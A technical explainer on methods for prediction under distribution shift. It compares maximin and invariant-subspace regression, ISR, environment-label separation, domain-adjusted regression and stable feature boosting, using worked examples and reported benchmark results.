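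The maximin estimate depends on how the observations are grouped. With G equal blocks of consecutive observations, the average weight on Z₁ in the last block is 1 + 1/G, so the maximin weight is about 1.33 with three blocks and 1.1 with ten. Using more blocks brings the weight closer to the true minimum but leaves fewer observations in each block. For data with no known structure, Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest drawing groups at random. In the running example, every random group would have an average weight near 2, so the estimator would reproduce the pooled fit.

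In their exchange-rate example, three consecutive blocks were enough for the maximin fit, unlike least squares, to perform about as well on the test data as in training.

### What the two guarantees cover

If the input covariances are constant, the maximin predictor explains at least Var(X·β_mm) for every coefficient vector in the record and for every weighted average of them. This guarantee does not require a stable direction, or even a split of the inputs, but it covers only weighted averages of coefficient vectors already seen.

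The guarantee for β_inv also covers coefficients far outside the historical range, provided they differ from past ones only within S_res. However, it depends on the generalisation assumption.

Lazzaretto and colleagues note that β_inv never explains more variance than the maximin predictor within the historical record. When the covariances are constant, β_inv explains the same amount of variance at every time, and the maximin predictor's lowest explained variance is at least that amount.

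This ranking can fail at individual times if the covariances change. Suppose the weight on Z₂ is always 1. At one time, both mixtures have variance 1 and the weight on Z₁ is 1. At another, Z₁ still has variance 1 but its weight is −1, and Z₂ has variance 10. The maximin predictor gives both mixtures a weight of 1 and explains 2 units of variance at the first time and 7 at the second, while β_inv explains 1 unit and 10 units, respectively.

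The maximin and invariant predictors coincide once the historical data vary enough. If the historical data in the running example had included the later test period, the weight on Z₁ would have ranged from about −1.5 to 3. Because this range includes zero, the maximin weight on Z₁ would have been zero under constant covariances, as in β_inv. The methods therefore differ most in practice when a future shift is larger than any in the past.

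### A severe shift and a mild one

Let w be the current weight on Z₁ in the running example, and let both variances be 0.5. A predictor with weight b on Z₁ and weight 2 on Z₂ has an explained variance of

2 + 0.5·b·(2w − b)

where b is 0 for β_inv, 1 for maximin and 2 for the pooled fit.

| Current weight on Z₁ | β_inv | Maximin | Pooled | True coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2 | 0 | −3 | 3.125 |
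| 0.8 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.32 |
| 1.8 | 2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.62 |

In the top row, β_inv still explains 2 of the 3.125 units that the true coefficients would explain. The maximin predictor does no better than a constant, and the pooled fit does considerably worse than a constant.

The order reverses in the bottom row, where the weight has risen from 1 at the end of the record to 1.8. The pooled fit is almost perfect there, and β_inv misses nearly half of the explainable variance. The maximin predictor does best in the middle row, which shows a small move outside the historical range.

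By the same formula, a positive weight b on Z₁ improves the prediction if w is greater than b/2 and worsens it if w is less. The maximin predictor therefore beats β_inv when w is greater than 0.5, and the pooled fit beats β_inv when w is greater than 1.

In Lazzaretto and colleagues' test period for this example, w falls from 1 to about −1.5. The maximin predictor is better than β_inv for roughly the first 68 of the 350 steps and worse after that. If the variances average 0.5, the average explained variance over the whole period is 2 for β_inv, 1.1 for maximin and −0.8 for the pooled fit.

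### The price of caution

Over the historical record, the average explained variance is 2 for β_inv, 3.5 for maximin and 4 for the pooled fit. Switching from the pooled fit to β_inv therefore halves the explained variance for as long as the future resembles the past.

Whether to predict with the invariant part alone depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a large shift is. If the variance of Z₁ is unrelated to w, the weight on Z₁ that gives the best average performance is the expected value of w. The pooled fit is therefore the better choice if the forecaster expects future weights to average 2, as past ones did, and β_inv is better if the forecaster expects them to average zero.

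Suppose that w will be either −1.5 or 1.8. The pooled fit has a higher expected explained variance than β_inv if the probability of −1.5 is below 24 per cent, and the maximin predictor does if it is below 39 per cent. Theorem 2 does not use these probabilities, so it is most useful when a forecaster has no basis for estimating them, or when one very bad period would do more harm than many good periods could offset.

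### A simulated test outside the historical range

Lazzaretto and colleagues also use their ten-input simulation to test zero-shot prediction. The three drifting coefficients never fall below about −0.25 in the historical data, but all equal −1 in the 250 test observations. They compare predictions from the true β_inv, estimates of it from records of different lengths, the pooled fit and a maximin fit computed by magging.

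On the test data, the true β_inv has a positive R², as the theory predicts, and so does its estimate when the record is long enough. The pooled and maximin fits have a negative R². In a related simulation with 6,000 historical observations, however, the estimated invariant component explained the least variance of the three estimators on the historical data, before the shift.

The estimate needs a long record because a small error in the estimated subspace can make a supposedly safe predictor harmful after a large shift. As a rough example, if the ten rotated inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the seven stable coefficients, each equal to 0.2, explain 0.28 units of variance. If estimation error puts a weight of b on each drifting direction, where the true weight is −1, the resulting loss is 3b(2 + b), which cancels the entire gain when b is about 0.05.

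In the simulation with rapidly changing coefficients, the estimated β_inv again keeps a positive R² when the record is long enough. Both simulations show that the method can withstand a shift larger than any in the record. But the split holds exactly in the test data by design, and the shift is large enough to hurt the other methods, so the results do not show how often real shifts have this form.

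### The light tunnel

The test on real data uses one of two small laboratories, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, that Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann built for *The Causal Chambers* (2024). They built them because researchers often lack real datasets with a known correct answer. The physics of both is well understood, and a computer can change the settings and record measurements without supervision.

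The light tunnel has a coloured light source at one end and two polarising filters on rotating frames. Sensors measure the light before, between and after the filters. Two small LEDs sit near the last sensor, beyond the filters, so turning the filters doesn't affect the LEDs' light.

Lazzaretto and colleagues predict the infrared reading of this last sensor from the brightness of the main source and of the two LEDs, without using the angle θ between the filters. The effect of the main source is proportional to cos²(θ). Gamella generated the 7,000 historical and 1,000 test observations for this experiment.

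| Predictor | R² on historical data | R² on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant component | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Pooled regression | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Maximin | 0.477 | −2.194 |

Only the invariant component does better than a constant prediction on the test data. The maximin fit gives up little accuracy on the historical data and greatly reduces the damage from the shift, but it still does much worse than a constant.

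The negative R² values show that the predictions varied too much. R² equals 2c − P, where P is the variance of the predictions and c is their covariance with the reading, both divided by the variance of the reading. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so c is at most √P. An R² of −10.703 therefore means that the pooled predictions varied at least 4.4 times as much as they should have. For the maximin predictions, the factor is at least 2.8.

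This also helps to establish what changed in the test data. The results make more sense if cos²(θ), which Lazzaretto and colleagues plot over time, became much smaller, leaving the main source with little effect on the sensor. They describe the angle itself as much smaller, but that would have strengthened the main source's effect. The pooled weight would then have been too low, but it would still have explained some variance. The increase in the invariant component's R² also fits a smaller cos²(θ), since the LEDs would then account for a larger share of the remaining variation.

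#### Why the invariant subspace has one dimension

The estimated invariant subspace is a single line, with weights in the ratio 0.14 to 0.96 to 0.25 on the main source, the first LED and the second LED. The correlation of −0.107 between the second LED and the main source probably explains the missing dimension. This small correlation matters because the main source is much stronger than the LEDs. If the source accounts for half of the variance of the reading and each LED for 2 per cent, roughly in line with the historical R² values, the source contributes 0.71 standard deviations of the reading and each LED 0.14. A regression on the second LED alone would also include −0.107 × 0.71 = −0.08 from the source, which cancels more than half of the LED's own effect. If the filters turned so that the effect of the source doubled, the apparent effect of the LED would vanish.

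The second LED was unstable in these data by the zero-covariance condition. Its correlation with the source was −0.107, which is far too large to be due to chance with 7,000 observations. The first LED's correlation with the source was only 0.004, which is not distinguishable from zero and would change the LED's apparent effect by about 2 per cent.

#### What an R² of 0.062 is worth

An R² of 0.062 means that the invariant component reduced the variance of the errors by 6.2 per cent compared with predicting a constant, and the typical error by only about 3 per cent. For most practical purposes, a constant would have been nearly as good.

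The value is low because most of the variation in the reading came from the main source, whose weight nobody could know without the angle or recent labels. The LEDs had small but statistically significant effects in both parts of the data, so the low value doesn't mean that the method missed a large stable effect. In tests by Gamella and colleagues, two causal discovery algorithms recovered the strong effects of the main source but also struggled to detect those of the extra LEDs, which show up only when the source is dim or the filters block most of its light.

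The R² values also leave out any constant offset in the zero-shot predictions. When the filters turn, the average reading changes too, and a forecaster without new labels doesn't know the new average. This doesn't affect the ranking of the predictors as long as the average inputs stay the same, because every linear predictor whose intercept matches the historical mean then has the same offset. But the offset can add more error than β_inv removes. In the running example, suppose Z₁ had a mean of 1 and its weight moved from an average of 2 to −1.5. All the predictions would be too high by 3.5 on average, which would add 12.25 to the mean squared error, while β_inv reduces that error by only 2.

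The main benefit in the tunnel was therefore avoiding the large losses of the pooled and maximin fits. Once recent labels were available, keeping the invariant component fixed and refitting only the residual part also did slightly better than a rolling-window regression.

Gamella and colleagues found a similar trade-off when predicting the reading of the tunnel's first light sensor. A regression on only the light source's colour settings, which directly cause that reading, had the most stable error across interventions. Adding other variables improved accuracy under the training conditions but reduced it when an intervention affected those variables. The researchers regard the devices as a sanity check for methods meant to work in many settings, and warn that good performance on them may not carry over to more complex systems.

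## Finding the split from labelled environments

In the light tunnel, the analyst had one long record and no labels marking when conditions changed. Other problems come with a few data sets from known environments, each containing many observations, and the target is often a class, such as healthy or ill, instead of a number. For this setting, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) present invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR) in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. ISR finds stable directions by comparing the means or covariances of the inputs between environments.

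### A label with stable and spurious features

ISR starts from a model that Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2021. The label y is 1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. Given the label, two groups of hidden features have normal distributions:

z_c ~ N(y·μ_c, σ_c²·I)

z_e ~ N(y·μ_e, σ_e²·I)

where the first entry is the mean, the second is the covariance matrix, and I is the identity matrix. The features in z_c have the same distribution given the label in every environment. The d_s features in z_e are called spurious, because they help predict the label in some environments but their mean and variance depend on the environment e. In photographs of cows and camels, for example, the shape of the animal would belong to z_c. The background would belong to z_e, since cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but how often they do so varies from place to place.

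The analyst observes neither group directly, only the mixture

x = A·z_c + B·z_e

The matrices A and B are the same in every environment, and there are as many inputs as hidden features, so in principle the mixing can be undone. The goal is the best classifier that uses only z_c, which has weights 2μ_c/σ_c² and intercept log(η/(1 − η)). Class frequencies are fixed in this model, but if they changed, only the intercept would change.

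### Comparing class means

Among observations with y = 1, the inputs in environment e have the mean Aμ_c + Bμ_e. The first term is common to all environments, so any difference between two of these means is a combination of the columns of B. ISR-Mean uses this fact in four steps:

1. In each environment, average the inputs of all observations with y = 1.
2. Subtract the overall average of these means and run a principal component analysis on the differences.
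3. Discard the d_s directions with the most variation and keep the directions perpendicular to them, along which the means do not vary.
4. Project all the training data onto the kept directions and fit one classifier to the pooled data.

A kept direction p is perpendicular to every column of B, so p·x equals p·A·z_c, which has no term from the spurious features.

For example, suppose the inputs are x₁ = z_c + z_e and x₂ = z_e, where z_c is a stable feature and z_e is a spurious one. Both features have variance 1 given the label, and the two classes are equally frequent. The stable feature has class mean μ_c = 1 in both environments, while the spurious feature has class mean μ_e = 3 in the first and 1 in the second. The class mean of the inputs (x₁, x₂) is therefore (4, 3) in the first environment and (2, 1) in the second. These means differ only along (1, 1), so ISR-Mean discards that direction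 and keeps (1, −1), which recovers the stable feature because x₁ − x₂ = z_c.

A pooled least-squares fit of the label gives 0.25·x₁, which weights the two hidden features equally. It classifies 96 per cent of the training cases correctly, compared with 84 per cent for x₁ − x₂. In a new environment with μ_e = −3, the pooled rule's accuracy falls to 8 per cent, while that of x₁ − x₂ stays at 84 per cent.

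Averaging within each class is essential. The classes are equally frequent and have opposite means, so the overall mean of the inputs is zero in every environment. Comparing overall means would therefore reveal no variation to discard.

### Comparing class covariances

ISR-Cov follows the same plan with covariance matrices instead of means. Among observations with y = 1, the covariance matrix in environment e is σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ. Subtracting the matrix of one environment from that of another removes the first term:

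Σ₁ − Σ₂ = (σ₁² − σ₂²)·BBᵀ

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the spurious features in the two environments. The analyst computes the eigenvectors of this difference, keeps those whose eigenvalues are zero (or, with real data, closest to zero), and fits a classifier to the projected data as before. In the example, suppose the variance of the spurious feature is 4 in one environment and 1 in the other. The difference is 3·[1, 1; 1, 1], which has eigenvalue 6 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so ISR-Cov keeps the same direction as ISR-Mean.

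If the two variances are nearly equal, sampling noise hides the difference between the zero and nonzero eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation for several pairs of environments and average the resulting subspaces.

### How many environments are enough

With E environments there are E class means, and their deviations from the overall average span at most E − 1 dimensions. ISR-Mean can therefore find all the spurious directions only if E is at least d_s + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that d_s + 1 environments are enough if each has unlimited data and the deviations don't happen to span fewer than d_s dimensions.

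Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with the same best rule in every environment, needs the same number of environments. Wang and colleagues credit the proof to Rosenfeld and colleagues. With fewer environments, both methods can accept spurious features. Suppose two spurious features always have variance 1, and their means in class 1 are (2, 0) in one environment and (0, 2) in the other. Their sum has mean 2 and variance 2 in both environments, so the best rule for predicting the label from it is also the same. Invariant risk minimisation would use the sum because it improves accuracy. ISR-Mean would keep it too, because the means differ only along (1, −1). In a third environment with means (−1, −1), the sum points to the wrong class. Both methods would have rejected the sum if the training data had included this environment.

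Two environments are enough for ISR-Cov, however many spurious features there are, because a single difference of covariance matrices covers all the columns of B. In the case above, if the variance of both spurious features were 2 in the second environment, the difference would reveal both of them. Invariant risk minimisation would still fail, because the ratio of mean to variance, which determines the best rule, is the same in both environments for the first spurious feature plus twice the second. This combination has mean 2 and variance 5 in one environment, and mean 4 and variance 10 in the other.

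This advantage depends on the strong assumption that all spurious features share one variance, which therefore changes for all of them at once. If the background colour in a set of photographs became more variable but the lighting did not, the difference of covariance matrices would reveal only the colour, and ISR-Cov would treat the lighting as stable. ISR-Mean makes no assumption about how the variances change, but it needs the means to move in enough different directions. Invariant risk minimisation has a non-convex objective, so a numerical search can stop at a poor solution even with enough environments. Both ISR methods avoid this problem because they need only an eigenvector calculation and a standard classifier fit.

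When there are too few environments for ISR-Mean, *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) recommends discarding only the E − 1 directions in which the means visibly vary. With ten environments and twenty spurious features, this would remove nine directions and leave eleven spurious dimensions in the classifier's inputs.

### More classes and numerical targets

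The 2023 paper extends ISR-Mean to k classes. The analyst runs the principal component analysis separately for each class, which gives up to E − 1 spurious directions per class, then keeps the directions perpendicular to all of them. Together, the spurious directions can cover all d_s spurious dimensions if k(E − 1) is at least d_s, so the method needs d_s/k, rounded up, plus one environments. With five spurious features and three classes, three environments are enough.

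By this count, two classes and five spurious features would need four environments, but ISR-Mean needs six. This is because the two class means are exact opposites in the original model, so the second class adds no new information. The multi-class version drops this symmetry and requires the class means to move in different directions.

For regression there is no class to condition on, so Wang and colleagues use a different model. The stable features now cause the target:

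y = w·z_c + b

z_e = W_e·z_c + b_e

The weights w and the distribution of z_c are the same in every environment, while W_e and b_e vary. ISR-Regression applies the steps of ISR-Mean to the overall input means and again needs d_s + 1 environments.

ISR-Regression finds this split without using the target, so, like stationary subspace analysis, it discards a stable feature if its mean moves between environments. If z_c has mean zero, the method also keeps a spurious feature that equals z_c in one environment and −z_c in the other, because its mean is zero in both. The assumptions exclude both cases, but an analyst cannot rule them out by looking at the means. The model also requires a target without noise, a condition few real problems would satisfy.

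### Tests on simulated and real data

Wang and colleagues simulated data with five stable and five spurious features, between 2 and 10 environments, and 10,000 observations per environment. In the test data, they shuffled the spurious features across observations to break any relation to the label. On data resembling the model above, ISR-Mean matched the best possible invariant classifier once there were six environments, as the theory predicts, while invariant risk minimisation needed more. ISR-Cov matched it with two environments, but only after Wang and colleagues changed the simulation so that the spurious variances differed. ISR-Cov relies on such differences, and all variances were equal in the original version.

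The 2023 simulations with more classes and with numerical targets also roughly agreed with the theory. With too few environments, ISR-Regression still had a lower error than a pooled fit, and invariant risk minimisation did worse than the pooled fit.

Real images and texts don't follow a linear model, so Wang and colleagues applied ISR to the features in the last hidden layer of a trained neural network and replaced only the final linear classifier. They used three data sets:

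- Waterbirds contains pictures of water and land birds, most of them on a matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.
- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men are rare.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards the other. Contradictions often contain words such as "never".

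The table shows each classifier's accuracy, in per cent, on the group where it did worst, such as waterbirds on land. GroupDRO is a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss.

| Data and training method | Original classifier | With ISR-Mean | With ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 62.9 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| Waterbirds, GroupDRO | 90.8 | 90.4 | 91.0 |
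| CelebA, ordinary training | 46.4 | 55.4 | 79.7 |
| CelebA, GroupDRO | 88.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| MultiNLI, ordinary training | 66.0 | 72.6 | 74.2 |
| MultiNLI, GroupDRO | 78.4 | 79.0 | 78.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that ISR improved accuracy on the worst group in every case. ISR-Mean with GroupDRO on Waterbirds did not, but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. The gains were large after ordinary training and mostly small after GroupDRO. On all three data sets, GroupDRO alone did better than ordinary training followed by either version of ISR. Average accuracy changed little in most cases, but ISR-Cov lowered it from 95.1 to 90.1 per cent on CelebA after ordinary training.

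GroupDRO needs an environment label for every training example, whereas ISR can use a partly labelled set. On Waterbirds, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4 per cent worst-group accuracy with labels for a random 10 per cent of the images, and ISR-Cov reached 80.9 per cent with labels for half the images.

These tests are easier than the problem ISR is meant to solve, because the environments were the spurious attributes themselves (water or land background, male or female, negation or no negation), so the analyst had to know in advance which attribute was misleading. With only two environments, ISR-Mean can also identify just one spurious direction, so the results on real data provide little evidence about how many environments are needed in practice.

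Another test used CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, and again replaced only the final classifier. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 53.0 per cent with a standard classifier, 71.8 with ISR-Mean and 55.8 with ISR-Cov. Giving more weight to examples from rare groups raised the standard classifier to 82.5 per cent without ISR, and adding ISR-Mean raised it to 85.1. ISR-Mean did better than ISR-Cov here, but ISR-Cov had been clearly better on the other Waterbirds network after ordinary training, so neither version is a safe default.

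The 2023 results for the extensions are more modest. One test used images of the ten digits, with colours that matched the digit in training but were random in the test data. The multi-class version raised average accuracy from 58.2 to 78.5 per cent after ordinary training, and from 73.9 to 82.0 after invariant risk minimisation. The best achievable was about 99. In a regression test, models predicted the rotation of a clothing item whose colour was correlated with the angle. ISR-Regression reduced the typical error from 0.262 to 0.247, which closed about a tenth of the gap to a reference model unaffected by the correlation, whose error was 0.112. For predicting the university grades of law students, ISR-Regression raised R² from 0.224 to 0.239, compared with 0.321 for a model trained on the test distribution.

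### When the relation to the target changes everywhere

ISR needs features whose relation to the label is the same in all environments. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the mechanism that produces the label to change. They use a structural causal model, which has an equation for computing each variable from its direct causes and independent noise. Most of these equations, including the label's, can differ between environments. They assume that the analyst has inputs from the new environment, but no labels.

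Their condition, environment-label separation, is that for some subset S of the inputs

P(Y = y | X_S = x) in environment e = ρ_y(x, ψ^e(x))

The function ρ_y must be the same in every environment, so the analyst can learn it from the training data. The function ψ^e may change, but it does not involve the label, so the analyst can estimate it from the new inputs alone.

An effect of the label can provide such a pair of functions. Suppose that X₁ influences the label, and that X₂ depends on both through X₂ = g_Y(X₁) + noise, where the functions g₁ and g₂ for the two classes never change. Averaging over the classes gives

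E[X₂ | X₁ = x] = g₁(x)·P(Y = 1 | x) + g₂(x)·P(Y = 2 | x)

Since the two probabilities add up to 1,

P(Y = 1 | x) = (E[X₂ | X₁ = x] − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x))

The analyst learns g₁ and g₂ from labelled training data and the average of X₂ given X₁ from the new, unlabelled data. If g₁(x) = 3 and g₂(x) = −1 at some x, and X₂ averages 2 there in the new environment, the probability of class 1 is 0.75. In a training environment where X₂ averaged 0 at the same x, that probability was 0.25. The analyst can therefore measure how the relation between X₁ and the label has changed without seeing a new label.

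The method is unreliable wherever X₂ is nearly the same for both classes, because any error in the estimated average is divided by g₁(x) − g₂(x). With L classes, it needs L − 1 effects of the label whose mechanisms are unchanged. If fewer are available, Goddard and Xiang assume a logistic model for the class probabilities and fit its coefficients to the same equations. Hidden causes of the label are a problem only if they also influence the chosen effects.

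The analyst usually doesn't know which variables are suitable effects, so the algorithm tries different choices of the effects and of S and gives each a score with two parts. The first estimates the error rate in the new environment from the classifier's own probabilities. The second is a penalty that grows when the average error in predicting the effects differs between training environments. The penalty compares only averages, and only in the training environments, so a mechanism that changes later can still receive a low penalty. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Goddard and Xiang suggest a random or greedy search when there are too many to try.

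In simulations with two classes and one suitable effect, the coefficients that determine the label ranged from 1 to 2 in training and from −4 to 0 in the test environment. The new method was right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 45 per cent for an ordinary neural network and about 50 per cent for stabilised regression, which searches for subsets of inputs with a constant relation to the target. Stabilised regression rarely found an acceptable subset, as expected when the label's own mechanism changes. With more classes, the new method was still the most accurate, but it was less accurate when only one effect was available.

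Goddard and Xiang also used the light tunnel of Gamella and colleagues, but predicted a cause of the sensor readings instead of a reading. The target was the brightness of the green light, in three levels, and the environments restricted it to a low, medium or high range. When trained on two environments and tested on the third, the neural-network version of their method was the most accurate in all three cases. Logistic regression and an ordinary network reached at most 50 per cent accuracy when the test range was low or high, and 25 per cent when it was medium. The interventions changed the target but not how the sensors responded to it, as the method assumes. Goddard and Xiang did not include ISR in either comparison.

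### What each method assumes about the target

The methods differ most in which part of the target's mechanism may change.

| Method | Change allowed in the target's mechanism | What must stay fixed | Data from the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov | None in the relation to the stable features | Stable features given the label, and class frequencies | None |
| ISR-Regression | None | Distribution of the stable features | None |
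| Time-based decomposition | Any change of coefficients within S_res | Coefficients on S_inv, and zero correlation between S_inv and S_res | None for β_inv, recent labels for δ_t |
| Environment-label separation | Any | Mechanisms of enough effects of the label | Inputs without labels |

ISR-Mean can find a stable direction that the time-based decomposition of Lazzaretto and colleagues cannot isolate, so the decomposition is not simply a more permissive version of ISR. In the example with x₁ = z_c + z_e, the covariance between z_c and z_e is 3 in one environment and 1 in the other, because both features depend on the label. No fixed mixture of the inputs is uncorrelated with z_c in both environments, so the decomposition cannot isolate z_c, even with axes that are not perpendicular. Yet 0.5·z_c is the best linear prediction from z_c in both environments and meets the zero-covariance condition.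 ISR-Mean finds this direction because z_c and z_e are uncorrelated within each class.

The running example with the drifting weight is the opposite case. If the inputs have mean zero throughout, their means don't vary, so ISR-Regression cannot identify the drifting direction and discard it. The method also assumes that the whole target is a fixed function of stable features, which excludes this kind of drift.

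Unlike either of these approaches, environment-label separation can update a drifting relation without new labels. It builds on a method for linear regression that Du and Xiang published in 2023. In a simple regression version, let Y = a·X₁ + noise, where a changes between environments, and let X₂ = X₁ + 2Y + noise. A regression of X₂ on X₁ has slope 1 + 2a, so a slope of −3 in new, unlabelled data implies that a is now −2. The time-based decomposition would need recent values of Y to learn this. But the same slope would appear if a were 1 and the effect of Y on X₂ had changed from 2 to −4. The predictions would then have the wrong sign, and the error would be undetectable from the slope.

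## Separating stable and unstable features in neural networks

No fixed weighted sum of pixel values can show whether a photograph contains a cow. A neural network first turns the pixels into features through many nonlinear layers, and its last layer is a linear classifier or regression on those features. An analyst can therefore look for stable directions among the features instead of the pixels, as Wang and colleagues did when they applied ISR to the last hidden layer.

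A linear split works only if the network already represents the relevant factors linearly. Suppose a stable factor s and an unstable factor u determine two features, h₁ = s + u² and h₂ = u. Any weighted sum that contains s also contains u², so no linear split isolates the stable factor. If the second feature were u² instead, h₁ − h₂ would equal s. The nonlinear function h₁ − h₂² recovers s from the original features, but an analyst who allows arbitrary nonlinear functions needs further assumptions to identify the right split among the many possible ones.

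### What ordinary training already provides

In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) tested whether networks fail under shift because their features are bad or because the last layer uses good features badly. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on several training environments without using any method to protect against shift. They then froze the features and fitted a new linear classifier to data from all the environments, including test-environment data that a forecaster would not have.

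This classifier was 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best methods of early 2022. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained on all the environments, but was about 5 points worse on a few of them. The same procedure did not work well on features from before the fine-tuning, so having many features does not by itself explain the result.

The features therefore contained enough information for a good linear rule. The experiment does not show how to find that rule without data from the test environment. With a few labels from that environment, an analyst can refit only the last layer, much as the time-based method refits its residual part to adaptation data.

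### Domain-adjusted regression

For the case without new labels, Rosenfeld and colleagues propose domain-adjusted regression (DARE). They assume that every environment distorts the same hidden factors in its own way. For a numerical target, the model is

x = A_e·ε, y = β*·ε + η

where x contains the frozen features, ε the hidden factors and η the noise. The weights β* are the same everywhere. The matrix A_e and the mean b_e of the hidden factors depend on the environment e, so the best coefficients on x change even though the relation between ε and y does not.

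Suppose y = 2ε + η, where ε is a hidden factor with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only feature is x. If x = ε in one environment and x = 4ε in another, the best coefficient on x falls from 2 to 0.5, and the time-based decomposition would put x in the residual subspace. But dividing x by its standard deviation in each environment, 1 in the first and 4 in the second, recovers ε, whose coefficient is 2 in both.

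With many features, the equivalent step is whitening, which subtracts the mean μ_e and multiplies by Σ_e^(−1/2), so that the new features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. DARE whitens each environment separately and fits one linear rule to all of them by minimising

Σ_e E[(β·Σ_e^(−1/2)(x − μ_e) − y)²], subject to β·Σ_e^(−1/2)μ_e = 0 for every e

For classification, a logistic loss replaces the squared error, and the constraint requires the average features of each environment to give all classes the same probability. The constraint is needed because the feature mean in the new environment is unknown. If the rule ignores every direction in which the training means lie, a new mean in those directions can't affect the prediction. Under the model, the solution for regression is the projection of β* onto the subspace perpendicular to all the b_e.

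The covariance matrix in the new environment is also unknown, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use the average of the training adjustments. In the example, the adjustments are 1 and 0.25, so their average is 0.625, which gives x a coefficient of 1.25. If x = 2ε in the new environment, the correct coefficient is 1, and the prediction still explains 3.75 of the 4 units of variance it could explain. If x = 8ε, the predictions are five times too large and much worse than predicting a constant. Unlabelled data from the new environment would be enough to find the right scale in both cases. But with many features, estimating the covariance well takes a lot of data, and in their experiments the version that uses unlabelled data did not outperform methods designed for unlabelled test data.

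Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE has the lowest possible worst-case error under two conditions. The new mean can move by at most a fixed amount, in directions where the training means varied, and the errors in the guessed covariance are limited. If the means vary in r dimensions, r environments are enough to find all of those dimensions, one fewer than ISR-Mean needs. They also prove a bound on the extra error when there are fewer environments.

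Whitening helps only if a change in the relation to the target also changes the covariance matrix. For example, the features x = 2ε and x = −2ε have the same variance, although their coefficients have opposite signs. In the running example, the weight on Z₁ falls without a corresponding change in its variance, so DARE would be close to the pooled fit.

The table shows the percentage accuracy, averaged over test environments, of linear classifiers fitted to the same frozen features on four image benchmarks.

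| Benchmark | Ordinary fit | Invariant risk minimisation | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| PACS | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| VLCS | 77.9 | 77.6 | 77.7 |
| DomainNet | 40.1 | 42.0 | 42.4 |

DARE gained about three points over the ordinary fit on Office-Home and nothing on VLCS. These gains are far smaller than those of the classifier that had seen the test environment, so DARE did not use most of the useful information in the features. The results also cast some doubt on the earlier poor record of invariant risk minimisation. It did 5 to 10 points worse than ordinary training on parts of DomainNet when other researchers used it to train a whole network. It did slightly better than the ordinary fit there when applied only to the last layer.

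### Reinterpreting unstable features without labels

An unstable feature can be very informative once its current relation to the label is known. Eastwood and colleagues (2023) show in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* how to learn this relation from unlabelled data. Their method, stable feature boosting, keeps a stable predictor fixed and uses its predictions as substitute labels (pseudo-labels) to refit a second predictor based on the unstable features.

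Let X_S be the stable features and X_U the unstable ones. The probability of the label Y given X_S must be the same in every environment, and X_S must give some information about Y in the new environment. The main condition is that X_S and X_U are independent given Y within each environment, so once the label is known, the stable features give no further information about the unstable ones.

For a label that is 0 or 1, the analyst draws a pseudo-label Ŷ that equals 1 with probability P(Y = 1 | X_S), and then fits a model that predicts Ŷ from X_U. Let a₀ and a₁ be the probabilities that the pseudo-label is right when the true label is 0 and 1. Because Ŷ depends only on X_S, the independence condition gives

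P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) = a₁·P(Y = 1 | X_U) + (1 − a₀)·(1 − P(Y = 1 | X_U))

Solving for the probability of the true label corrects the bias from the wrong pseudo-labels:

P(Y = 1 | X_U) = (P(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + a₀ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

The denominator is positive whenever X_S is informative. The two predictions then combine through their log-odds, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)):

logit P(Y = 1 | X_S, X_U) = logit P(Y = 1 | X_S) + logit P(Y = 1 | X_U) − logit P(Y = 1)

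The last term prevents the rule from counting the class frequencies twice.

#### An example with two features

Eastwood and colleagues test the method on data with two binary features and equally frequent classes. The stable feature agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in every environment. The unstable feature agrees with it 95 and 70 per cent of the time in the two training environments, but only 10 per cent of the time in the test environment. An ordinary classifier relies on the unstable feature because it agrees with the label 82.5 per cent of the time on average in training, so the classifier is right only 10 per cent of the time in the test environment.

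The stable predictor gives class 1 a probability of 0.75 when X_S = 1 and 0.25 when X_S = 0. A random pseudo-label is therefore right with probability 0.75·0.75 + 0.25·0.25 = 0.625 in both classes. The analyst can calculate this without new labels, because the stable relation has not changed. Among test cases with X_U = 1, the pseudo-label is 1 in 40 per cent of cases. The correction gives

(0.4 + 0.625 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.625 − 1) = 0.1

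which is the true probability of class 1. By the same calculation, the probability is 0.9 when X_U = 0. The combined predictions are as follows.

| X_S | X_U | Class 1 from X_S alone | Class 1 from X_U, corrected | Class 1 from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

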